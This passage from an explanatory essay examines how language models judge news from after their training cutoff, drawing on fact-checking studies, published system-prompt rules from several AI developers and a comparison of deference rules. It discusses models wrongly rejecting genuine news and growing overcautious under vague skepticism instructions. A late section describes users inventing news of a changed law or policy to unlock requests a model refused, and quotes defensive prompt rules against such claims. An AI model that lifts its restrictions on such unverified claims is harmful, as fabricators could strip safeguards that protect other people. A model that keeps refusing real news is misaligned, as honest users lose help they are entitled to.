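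These models are outdated, and newer ones may do better on the same pairs. The difference between test sets still matters, because a detector can score very well on crude falsehoods and no better than chance on carefully written ones.

### When search makes a model bolder

Yao, Sun and Xue describe another older experiment in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025). They had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM-4, write 92 news stories with planted errors, such as a volcano erupting in Massachusetts. They then extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand and asked the models to judge them.

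On the 697 claims from its own stories, GPT-4o gave no verdict 45 percent of the time and a wrong one 4.7 percent of the time. With Google results, it gave no verdict on only 16 percent, but wrong verdicts rose to 13 percent. The separate figures for true and false claims show what had changed:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it called false | 39% | 72% |
| True claims it called false | 2% | 15% |
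| True claims it called true | 87% | 68% |
| d′ for calling claims false | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Search made GPT-4o much more likely to call a claim false, but there is no sign that it made the model better at telling true claims from false ones. The d′ values are rough, since the 2 percent is only four claims. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. When Google returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict about two thirds of the time, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the model treated the empty list as a sign that the claim was false.

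### Genuine news that models call fake

Some models are more likely to label a true story fake if it is entertainment news rather than hard news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four leading models of early 2026 on the text of 1,421 genuine entertainment stories and 379 genuine hard news stories. GPT-5.2 labeled 21 percent of the entertainment stories and 12 percent of the hard news stories fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 18 percent and 7 percent, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors with either kind.

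A model that called everything real would make no errors on genuine stories, so those low rates do not show that Claude and Gemini are better at telling real stories from fake ones. Only DeepSeek's figures allow a fuller comparison. It caught 51 percent of 347 fake entertainment stories, which gives a d′ of about 1.

Writing style does not seem to explain the extra suspicion. When DeepSeek rewrote 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news, its own error rate stayed at 10 percent. GPT-5.2's rose from 22 to 32 percent, but that change could be due to chance. In a sample of 85 errors, the most common reason was that the model considered claims about private life impossible to verify, which justifies withholding judgment but not calling a story fake.

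Asking DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker corrected half of 155 errors without lowering the share of fakes it caught, which would mean it got better at telling real events from invented ones. But repeating the original prompt had already reversed 94 of DeepSeek's 249 errors, so its verdicts were unstable and chance may account for some of the improvement. The fact-checker prompt barely helped GPT-5.2.

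The stories come from a collection published in 2020, so many of these events may have appeared in the models' training data. Error rates on news from after the cutoff could be quite different.

### Teaching a model how misinformation persuades

The most promising result on recent events comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They sorted the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They described these groups to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7, answering as 50 simulated American adults. The 240 false claims and 40 true ones were about eight events the model reported no knowledge of, such as the collapse of a Baltimore bridge in March 2024.

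The researchers tested each part of the briefing separately. They also tried a simpler prompt, asking whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge. The table includes all the true claims, but only the false claims to which the model responded that it had no factual basis to judge. It also includes results for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true / false rating | GPT-4o-mini: AUC | Gemini: true / false rating | Gemini: AUC |
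|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 3.75 | 60% | 5.26 / 4.38 | 68% |
| Accuracy question | 3.89 / 3.65 | 59% | 5.11 / 3.95 | 70% |
| Techniques only | 4.20 / 2.90 | 77% | 4.82 / 4.38 | 60% |
| Techniques and reminder | 4.69 / 3.03 | 78% | 5.40 / 3.44 | 81% |

The accuracy question slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings of both true and false claims, without making it better at telling them apart. Information about the persuasion techniques alone made Gemini worse at this, because it rated true claims lower and false ones the same. With the reminder that a persuasion technique does not make a claim false, both models rated true claims higher and false ones lower, so they got better at telling them apart rather than just shifting all their ratings in one direction.

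However, the test favored the briefing. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and for 192 of the 240 it had instructions based on the same catalog of techniques. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and many were dry facts, such as the dates of the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting in Davos, so a model could do well by spotting persuasive language. Gemini's training data extend to January 2025, after most of these events, so only GPT-4o-mini's results clearly concern news from after the cutoff.

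In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues found that even the most convincing machine-written claims were less believable to the model than false claims that had actually circulated about the same events (2.94 compared with 3.13). A fabricated update also doesn't have to try to persuade anyone. The sentence "Elena Marsh replaced Paul Dreyer as chief executive of Norvik in March 2026" doesn't appeal to fear or hint at a conspiracy, so a briefing on persuasion techniques would give a model little reason to doubt it.

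## Rules for deferring on recent events

A model often cannot tell from a report's wording or content whether recent news is true, and in many conversations it cannot search, but it still has to reply. The simplest rule is to take the user's word about events after the cutoff, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so.

### The argument for deference

The argument runs as follows:

- The model has no record of events after its cutoff.
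- The world keeps changing, so some of what the model learned is now out of date.
- The person or page reporting a change is better placed to know about it than the model is.
- So the model should give way.

The premises about the missing record and the changing world hold whether or not the user's claim is true. When a user falsely says that Elena Marsh runs Norvik, the model still has no record of March 2026, and companies still replace their chief executives. Neither premise helps the model decide whether Marsh has the job, so the decision depends on the premise about the informant.

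Being "better placed" requires both access to the facts and honesty in reporting them. A fabricator usually has the access. Whoever made up Marsh's appointment knows better than anyone that it did not happen, but reports that it did. Senator Lee may have been honest about the fake Powell letter but no better informed than anyone else who had seen it. The argument works only if the informant has both qualities, and a model can rarely observe either. As the earlier calculation showed, a change in the share of honest reporters can make a probable claim improbable.

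"Giving way" can mean that the model stops insisting that Paul Dreyer runs Norvik, or that it asserts that Marsh does. The model has no record of events after its training cutoff, and things may have changed since then, which is reason enough to stop insisting that Dreyer has the job even if the user is lying. Asserting that Marsh has it also requires trusting the user. ChatGPT failed to do even the minimum when it told Wired that Maduro's capture "didn't happen", while Search Assist went too far by reporting Trump's death as fact.

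Almost any informant knows more about recent events than a model does. A defender of deference could point this out, but it doesn't settle whether the model should believe a particular informant. A sailor returning after a year at sea knows less about the news than any stranger on the dock, but would still be wise to doubt a stranger whose news requires handing over money.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

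A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison called it the only major AI lab to do this for its chat products, although xAI had posted changes to Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025.

The first prompts that Anthropic published are dated July 12, 2024 (Willison, 2024). Their wording is in an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System prompts*, and a spring 2026 copy of *System Prompts* covers the next models. PromptLayer, which sells prompt-management software, quotes a change from late 2024 in its blog post *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates*. The two most recent versions are in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table paraphrases the instructions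 on events after the cutoff.

| Date | Model | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from today |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never call such events unverified, rumors, alleged or inaccurate |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Search for more information |
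| February and April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Avoid agreeing with or denying claims, since the model can't verify them if search is off |
| September and November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that the model can't verify without search |

The November 2024 wording forbids the model to call a real event a rumor, but it doesn't guard against accepting an invented one. By August 2025 the rule covered both errors, and it still does in the prompts for chats without search.

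The comparison of the model to a well-informed person from the past has been kept since 2024, but it fits awkwardly with the later rule that the model should neither confirm nor deny claims about recent events. Someone in May 2026 who heard about a new prime minister from a visitor from the following November might be astonished, but would probably believe the visitor, who has lived through the months in between. The comparison therefore favors deferring to the user, which the later rule keeps the model from doing.

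The Sonnet 4.5 prompt tells the model to be especially careful to search for information about deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents, several of which are common subjects of fabricated claims. It also warns against drawing overconfident conclusions from search results "or lack thereof". A prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a separate rule for events just before the cutoff, which tells the model to answer but mention that its information may be limited. The Opus 4.1 prompt tells the model to think before accepting a correction, because "users sometimes make errors themselves".

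According to Anthropic's current index page, *System prompts*, the published text for current models is one version, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use unpublished versions, and system prompt updates do not apply to developers who use Claude through the API. Willison found in September 2026 that the unpublished parts included the guidelines on web search. The public can therefore read the rule for chats where Claude cannot check a claim, but not the current rule for weighing search results.

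The Opus 5 prompt also contains a notice about real events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so without the notice, a user who mentioned the suspension would seem to be making it up. In the prompt, Anthropic describes these events, states that Claude knows of them only from this notice, and instructs it to confirm them. Willison read the notice as a way to prevent wrong answers about the episode. The 2025 prompts included a similar notice about Trump's election victory.

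The notice is good evidence for a surprising story because users cannot edit that part of the context. But Anthropic has to choose and write each notice, so this method can cover only a handful of events.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Its central idea is a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as part of its public framework for model behavior. In the February 2025 version, the order is platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Platform rules come from OpenAI, and developers are the businesses that build products on its models. Retrieved web pages normally count as untrusted text, so a model should not obey commands it finds on them.

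The chain of command determines whose instructions a model follows, but not whose news it accepts. A user with the authority to instruct the model may be wrong about who runs Norvik even when a web page without that authority is right. For current events, OpenAI directs developers to the cutoff listed for each model and suggests supplying newer information through tools such as web search.

A published rule also describes what a developer wants, and models do not always comply. When OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec in March 2026, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores combine all the text-only parts of the document, so compliance with the rules on recent events could be better or worse.

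Google's public advice concerns dates. Tabbit reproduces Google's templates for developers using Gemini 3 Flash, which state that the year is 2026 and that the model's cutoff is January 2025, and include instructions to use the supplied date when writing search queries. This should help with models' tendency to assume that hardly any time has passed since training. The advice doesn't cover how the model should respond when a user says that someone has died.

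xAI's instructions for Grok have taken a different line. One version of the chat prompt told the model that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff, even though the company's documentation gives November 2024 for Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to PulseAugur's *xAI updates Grok API docs, revealing Grok 3 and 4 knowledge cutoff*. A model that believed this would treat its failure to remember an event as evidence that the event never happened. Such an instruction could easily contribute to an answer like the one in which Grok denied that Mark Carney had ever been prime minister.

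In July 2025, xAI also told Grok that web and X sources "cannot be trusted" on the model's own identity, behavior and preferences (Willison, 2025). Grok had been giving its surname as Hitler after searches that turned up jokes about it. The restriction makes sense because the subject attracts so many jokes and xAI can inform the model about it directly. However, it could also lead Grok to reject an accurate newspaper report about its own behavior.

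### Five rules and six claims

Suppose a model's training data end in late 2025 and its context gives a date in December 2026. Users tell it six things, of which four are inventions:

- Elena Marsh replaced Paul Dreyer as chief executive of Norvik in March 2026.
- Donald Trump died on June 7, 2026.
- A journal has retracted the main clinical trial behind the user's blood thinner.
- The Federal Reserve reversed its latest rate cut yesterday at an unscheduled meeting.

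The other two claims are genuine. One is that Andy Burnham is British prime minister, which announcements from the Prime Minister's Office in November 2026 confirm. In the model's training data, Keir Starmer was prime minister and Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester, with no seat in Parliament. By convention a prime minister needs a seat, so the claim implies at least two changes that are absent from that data.

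The other genuine claim is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had used it for years to argue that other problems were hard. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) records that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. To a model trained in 2025, this claim would look much like the many mistaken announcements amateurs make about famous problems.

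A developer could give the model any of these rules:

- Accept the claim.
- Neither confirm nor deny it.
- Reason from it conditionally and name its source.
- Search before answering.
- Ask for more evidence as the harm of being wrong grows.

The table shows what each rule would do if the model followed it perfectly.

| Claim | Accept | Neither confirm nor deny | Reason conditionally | Search first | More evidence as harm grows |
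|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's appointment (invented) | Wrong | No verdict | Drafts a letter to Marsh, naming the source | Rejects it if a register covers Norvik | Drafts the letter, but checks before sending a contract |
| Trump's death (invented) | Wrong | No verdict | Explains who would succeed him | Rejects it | Discusses it, but checks before publishing it |
| Retracted trial (invented) | Wrong | No verdict | Explains what a retraction would mean | Rejects it, using the journal's page | Advises no change of medicine without confirmation |
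| Rate reversal (invented) | Wrong | No verdict | Explains the effect on a mortgage | Rejects it, using the Fed's website | Explains the effect, but checks before a trade |
| Burnham as prime minister (genuine) | Right | No verdict | Drafts a letter to Burnham, naming the source | Confirms it | Drafts the letter |
| Refuted hypothesis (genuine) | Right | No verdict | Works out which results lose support | Confirms it | Revises lecture notes, but checks before publishing a paper |

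**Accepting the claim** lets a fabricator get any invention accepted by giving it a recent date, which encourages more inventions. It does no harm to an honest user when the news is real. But someone who pastes in an article because it looks suspicious gets no help, and someone who has been fooled gets what looks like independent confirmation of the hoax.

A model that **neither confirms nor denies** a claim about recent events does not endorse it. This still helps a fabricator a little, because the model gives the same reply to a claim about a routine appointment as to a claim that a president died after his vice president bit him. People who want to believe a story may also take the model's refusal to deny it as a hint that it is true.

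Anthropic's wording understates the loss to honest users. Someone who asks for a letter to Prime Minister Burnham and gets a paragraph about training cutoffs has to argue with the model or write the letter alone. The model could reduce both problems by adding how often such things happen, for example that companies often change chief executives, or by mentioning that a report of a president's death would be easy to check. Anthropic's wording allows this, since it rules out confirming and denying but not estimating. But the estimate has to be about frequency, because a model that called Burnham's appointment "probably false" would again be rejecting real news.

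Reasoning conditionally avoids asserting anything false, because a statement beginning with "if" can be true even when the condition is not met. For example, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, proofs that assume it no longer show that other problems are hard. That statement was as correct in 2020 as it is now. A student who asks about a reported refutation can therefore get all the consequences worked out without the model having to determine whether the news is true. For an honest user, the only drawback is reading a short qualifier such as "according to the article you pasted".

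Models also already tend to do what this rule requires. Sutradhar and Roger had trouble stopping their models from attributing claims about later events to the prompt. However, the attribution can get lost, as sometimes happens in long reports, and some outputs have no room for one. For example, an agent must either send the email to Marsh or not, and it needs more than this rule to decide.

**Searching first** gives the best answers in the table, settling five of the six claims and possibly Marsh's too. A fabricator gains mainly in data voids, where searches return little reliable information. For the refuted hypothesis, a model with proof-checking software can also run the machine-checked proof itself instead of relying on reports of it. No comparable test exists for an appointment or a death.

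The rule requires a working search tool, and it can be unfair to honest people who report obscure news if the model treats a search with no results as evidence against them.

**Asking for more evidence as harm grows** is the only one of these rules that deals directly with actions. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and H the harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

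p > H / (H + B)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the harm is nine times the benefit, its probability must exceed 0.9, and if the harm is 99 times the benefit, 0.99. Drafting a letter to Marsh does almost no harm if the news is false, so the model can go ahead on the user's word.

How much evidence a model should require depends on the harm an action could do if the claim is false, rather than on the claim's subject. Stopping a blood thinner because of an invented retraction could cause a stroke, so a model should require strong evidence before it supports doing that. If a user reports that the manufacturer has recalled a batch of the same drug, very weak evidence is enough for a model to recommend phoning a pharmacist before the next dose, because the call takes only a few minutes and may prevent serious harm if the report is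 true.

In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic applies a similar rule to doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. When a user asks about one, Claude must find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't, it must not give a number from memory. This is less convenient for honest parents, but it makes a page with a false dose much less likely to cause harm.

Under this rule, a fabricator can still get a model to accept small falsehoods, and several steps that look harmless may together cause harm. The model can also misjudge the harm. For example, it may treat an email address for a new chief executive as a minor detail, when someone could send a contract to that address.

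### When the claim would unlock a request

Some claims about recent events would change which requests a model accepts. For example, after a model declines a request, the user may reply that it is now allowed because the law changed last month or the model's developer revised its policy. Both kinds of change happen, and the model's training data doesn't include those made after the cutoff.

A user's claim about recent events is least reliable when it comes right after a refusal. Someone who says at that point that the law has changed stands to gain what the model was withholding, whether or not the claim is true, while someone who mentions Burnham when asking for help with a letter gains nothing by lying. Cheap talk carries no information after a refusal, because everyone who wants the request granted has the same reason to make the claim.

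The harm is also likely to be high. Developers reserve many refusals for requests that could hurt other people, so the threshold in the formula is close to 1, and no unsupported statement from the person who benefits can reach it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a model follows the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It would be odd if a user who cannot override such a limit by asking could do so by reporting news.

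Supporting text from the person who made the claim adds no evidence. A user can type an official-looking notice, paste in a supposed statute, or describe an announcement as easily for an invented change as for a real one. In its published prompts, Anthropic warns Claude to be cautious about tags in a user's message, even those labeled as coming from Anthropic, especially when their content conflicts with Claude's values. A web page also adds no evidence if the person making the claim could have written it.

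The model has to confirm a claim through a channel that the claim's author does not control. For a law, this could be the legislature's website, which the model opens itself. For the developer's policy, it could be the system prompt or further training. The export-control notice shows that Anthropic uses this channel when it wants to tell Claude about a recent event.

A developer can announce rule changes in the system prompt, so the absence of an announcement is evidence that a rule has not changed. Suppose Anthropic would put 95 percent of real relaxations of a rule into the system prompt before users began to mention them. The absence of a notice then divides the odds that the rule has been relaxed by 20. A model normally cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence about events after its cutoff, but it can do so for changes that its developer would announce to it. This evidence is weaker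 when a business uses the model through the API, because Anthropic's published prompts do not apply there.

Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder or warning that reduces Claude's restrictions. Claude can therefore treat any such message as fake without judging how authentic it looks. Anthropic takes a similar approach to claims about the past, telling Claude that earlier help with a dangerous request "is not authorization" to continue.

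Even a true claim about the law may not change what a model is allowed to do, because a developer's rules can be stricter than the law. For example, in the Fable 5.1 prompt of September 2026, Anthropic allows Claude to reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, although US copyright on works published in 1929 and 1930 had expired by January 1, 2026. A user who points this out about a song from 1930 is right about US law, but Claude still may not reproduce the lyrics under the prompt. Claude must also rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, not the user's word, and decline if it is unsure.

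That user loses something for no good reason, and so will others whenever a real change takes time to reach the model. The loss lasts until the developer updates the prompt, and people who need an answer sooner can use other sources. If the model accepted such claims for dangerous requests, anyone could remove a restriction by inventing news.

Claims that would add a restriction are less risky to accept, but they can still do damage. If a model believes a false report that a common painkiller is now illegal, it may refuse to discuss the drug with people who need advice about it. The model can check a new ban the same way it checks a new permission, but can be quicker to act cautiously in the meantime if waiting would do little harm.

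### Whether stricter rules bring back disbelief

One objection is that models already reject too much real news, and any rule that makes them harder to fool will also make them harder to correct. For example, a user in December 2026 would again have trouble convincing a model who the prime minister is.

The objection holds for a rule that requires a model to reject whatever it can't verify, because the model would then deny both genuine claims in the table whenever search was off. But a model can decline to assert a claim without denying it, and none of the four alternatives to acceptance requires it to deny anything without evidence. A developer can therefore forbid answers like ChatGPT's about Maduro without telling the model to believe everything.

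Reasoning conditionally meets the objection with the fewest drawbacks. The user who mentions Burnham gets the letter at once, and the student gets revised notes on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The drawback is that someone who invents a claim also gets a useful response, so the reader has to notice that the claim is attributed and take the attribution seriously.

If the model neither confirms nor denies recent events, it never tells users they are wrong, but a user who needs help and keeps hearing that the model can't confirm who the prime minister is may feel disbelieved anyway. Searching first avoids this problem for widely reported events, but leads to some disbelief about obscure ones unless the model also considers whether coverage was likely. Requiring more evidence as the potential harm grows leaves most ordinary conversation unaffected and mainly delays the few requests where an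 error would cause serious harm.

A practical version of the objection, that models may misapply a careful rule, is harder to answer. FutureBench's checking prompt, for example, prevented more correct answers than false ones in every model. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns in its entry on reasoning that a model can apply open-ended instructions such as "do not guess" too broadly and fail at basic logic or arithmetic. An instruction to be skeptical of recent news is similarly open-ended. "Name the source and continue with the task" is more specific, and a model is probably less likely to turn it into a general reluctance to answer, though nobody seems to have compared the two instructions on genuine and fabricated updates.

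Every rule has a drawback when the news is true, obscure and expensive to get wrong. Suppose an agent that pays invoices gets an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the change is real. No newspaper will report it, and the agent's records show only the old account. Many companies already require human staff in this position to phone the supplier on a number they had before the email arrived. An agent can follow the same rule, though the honest supplier then gets its money a day late.
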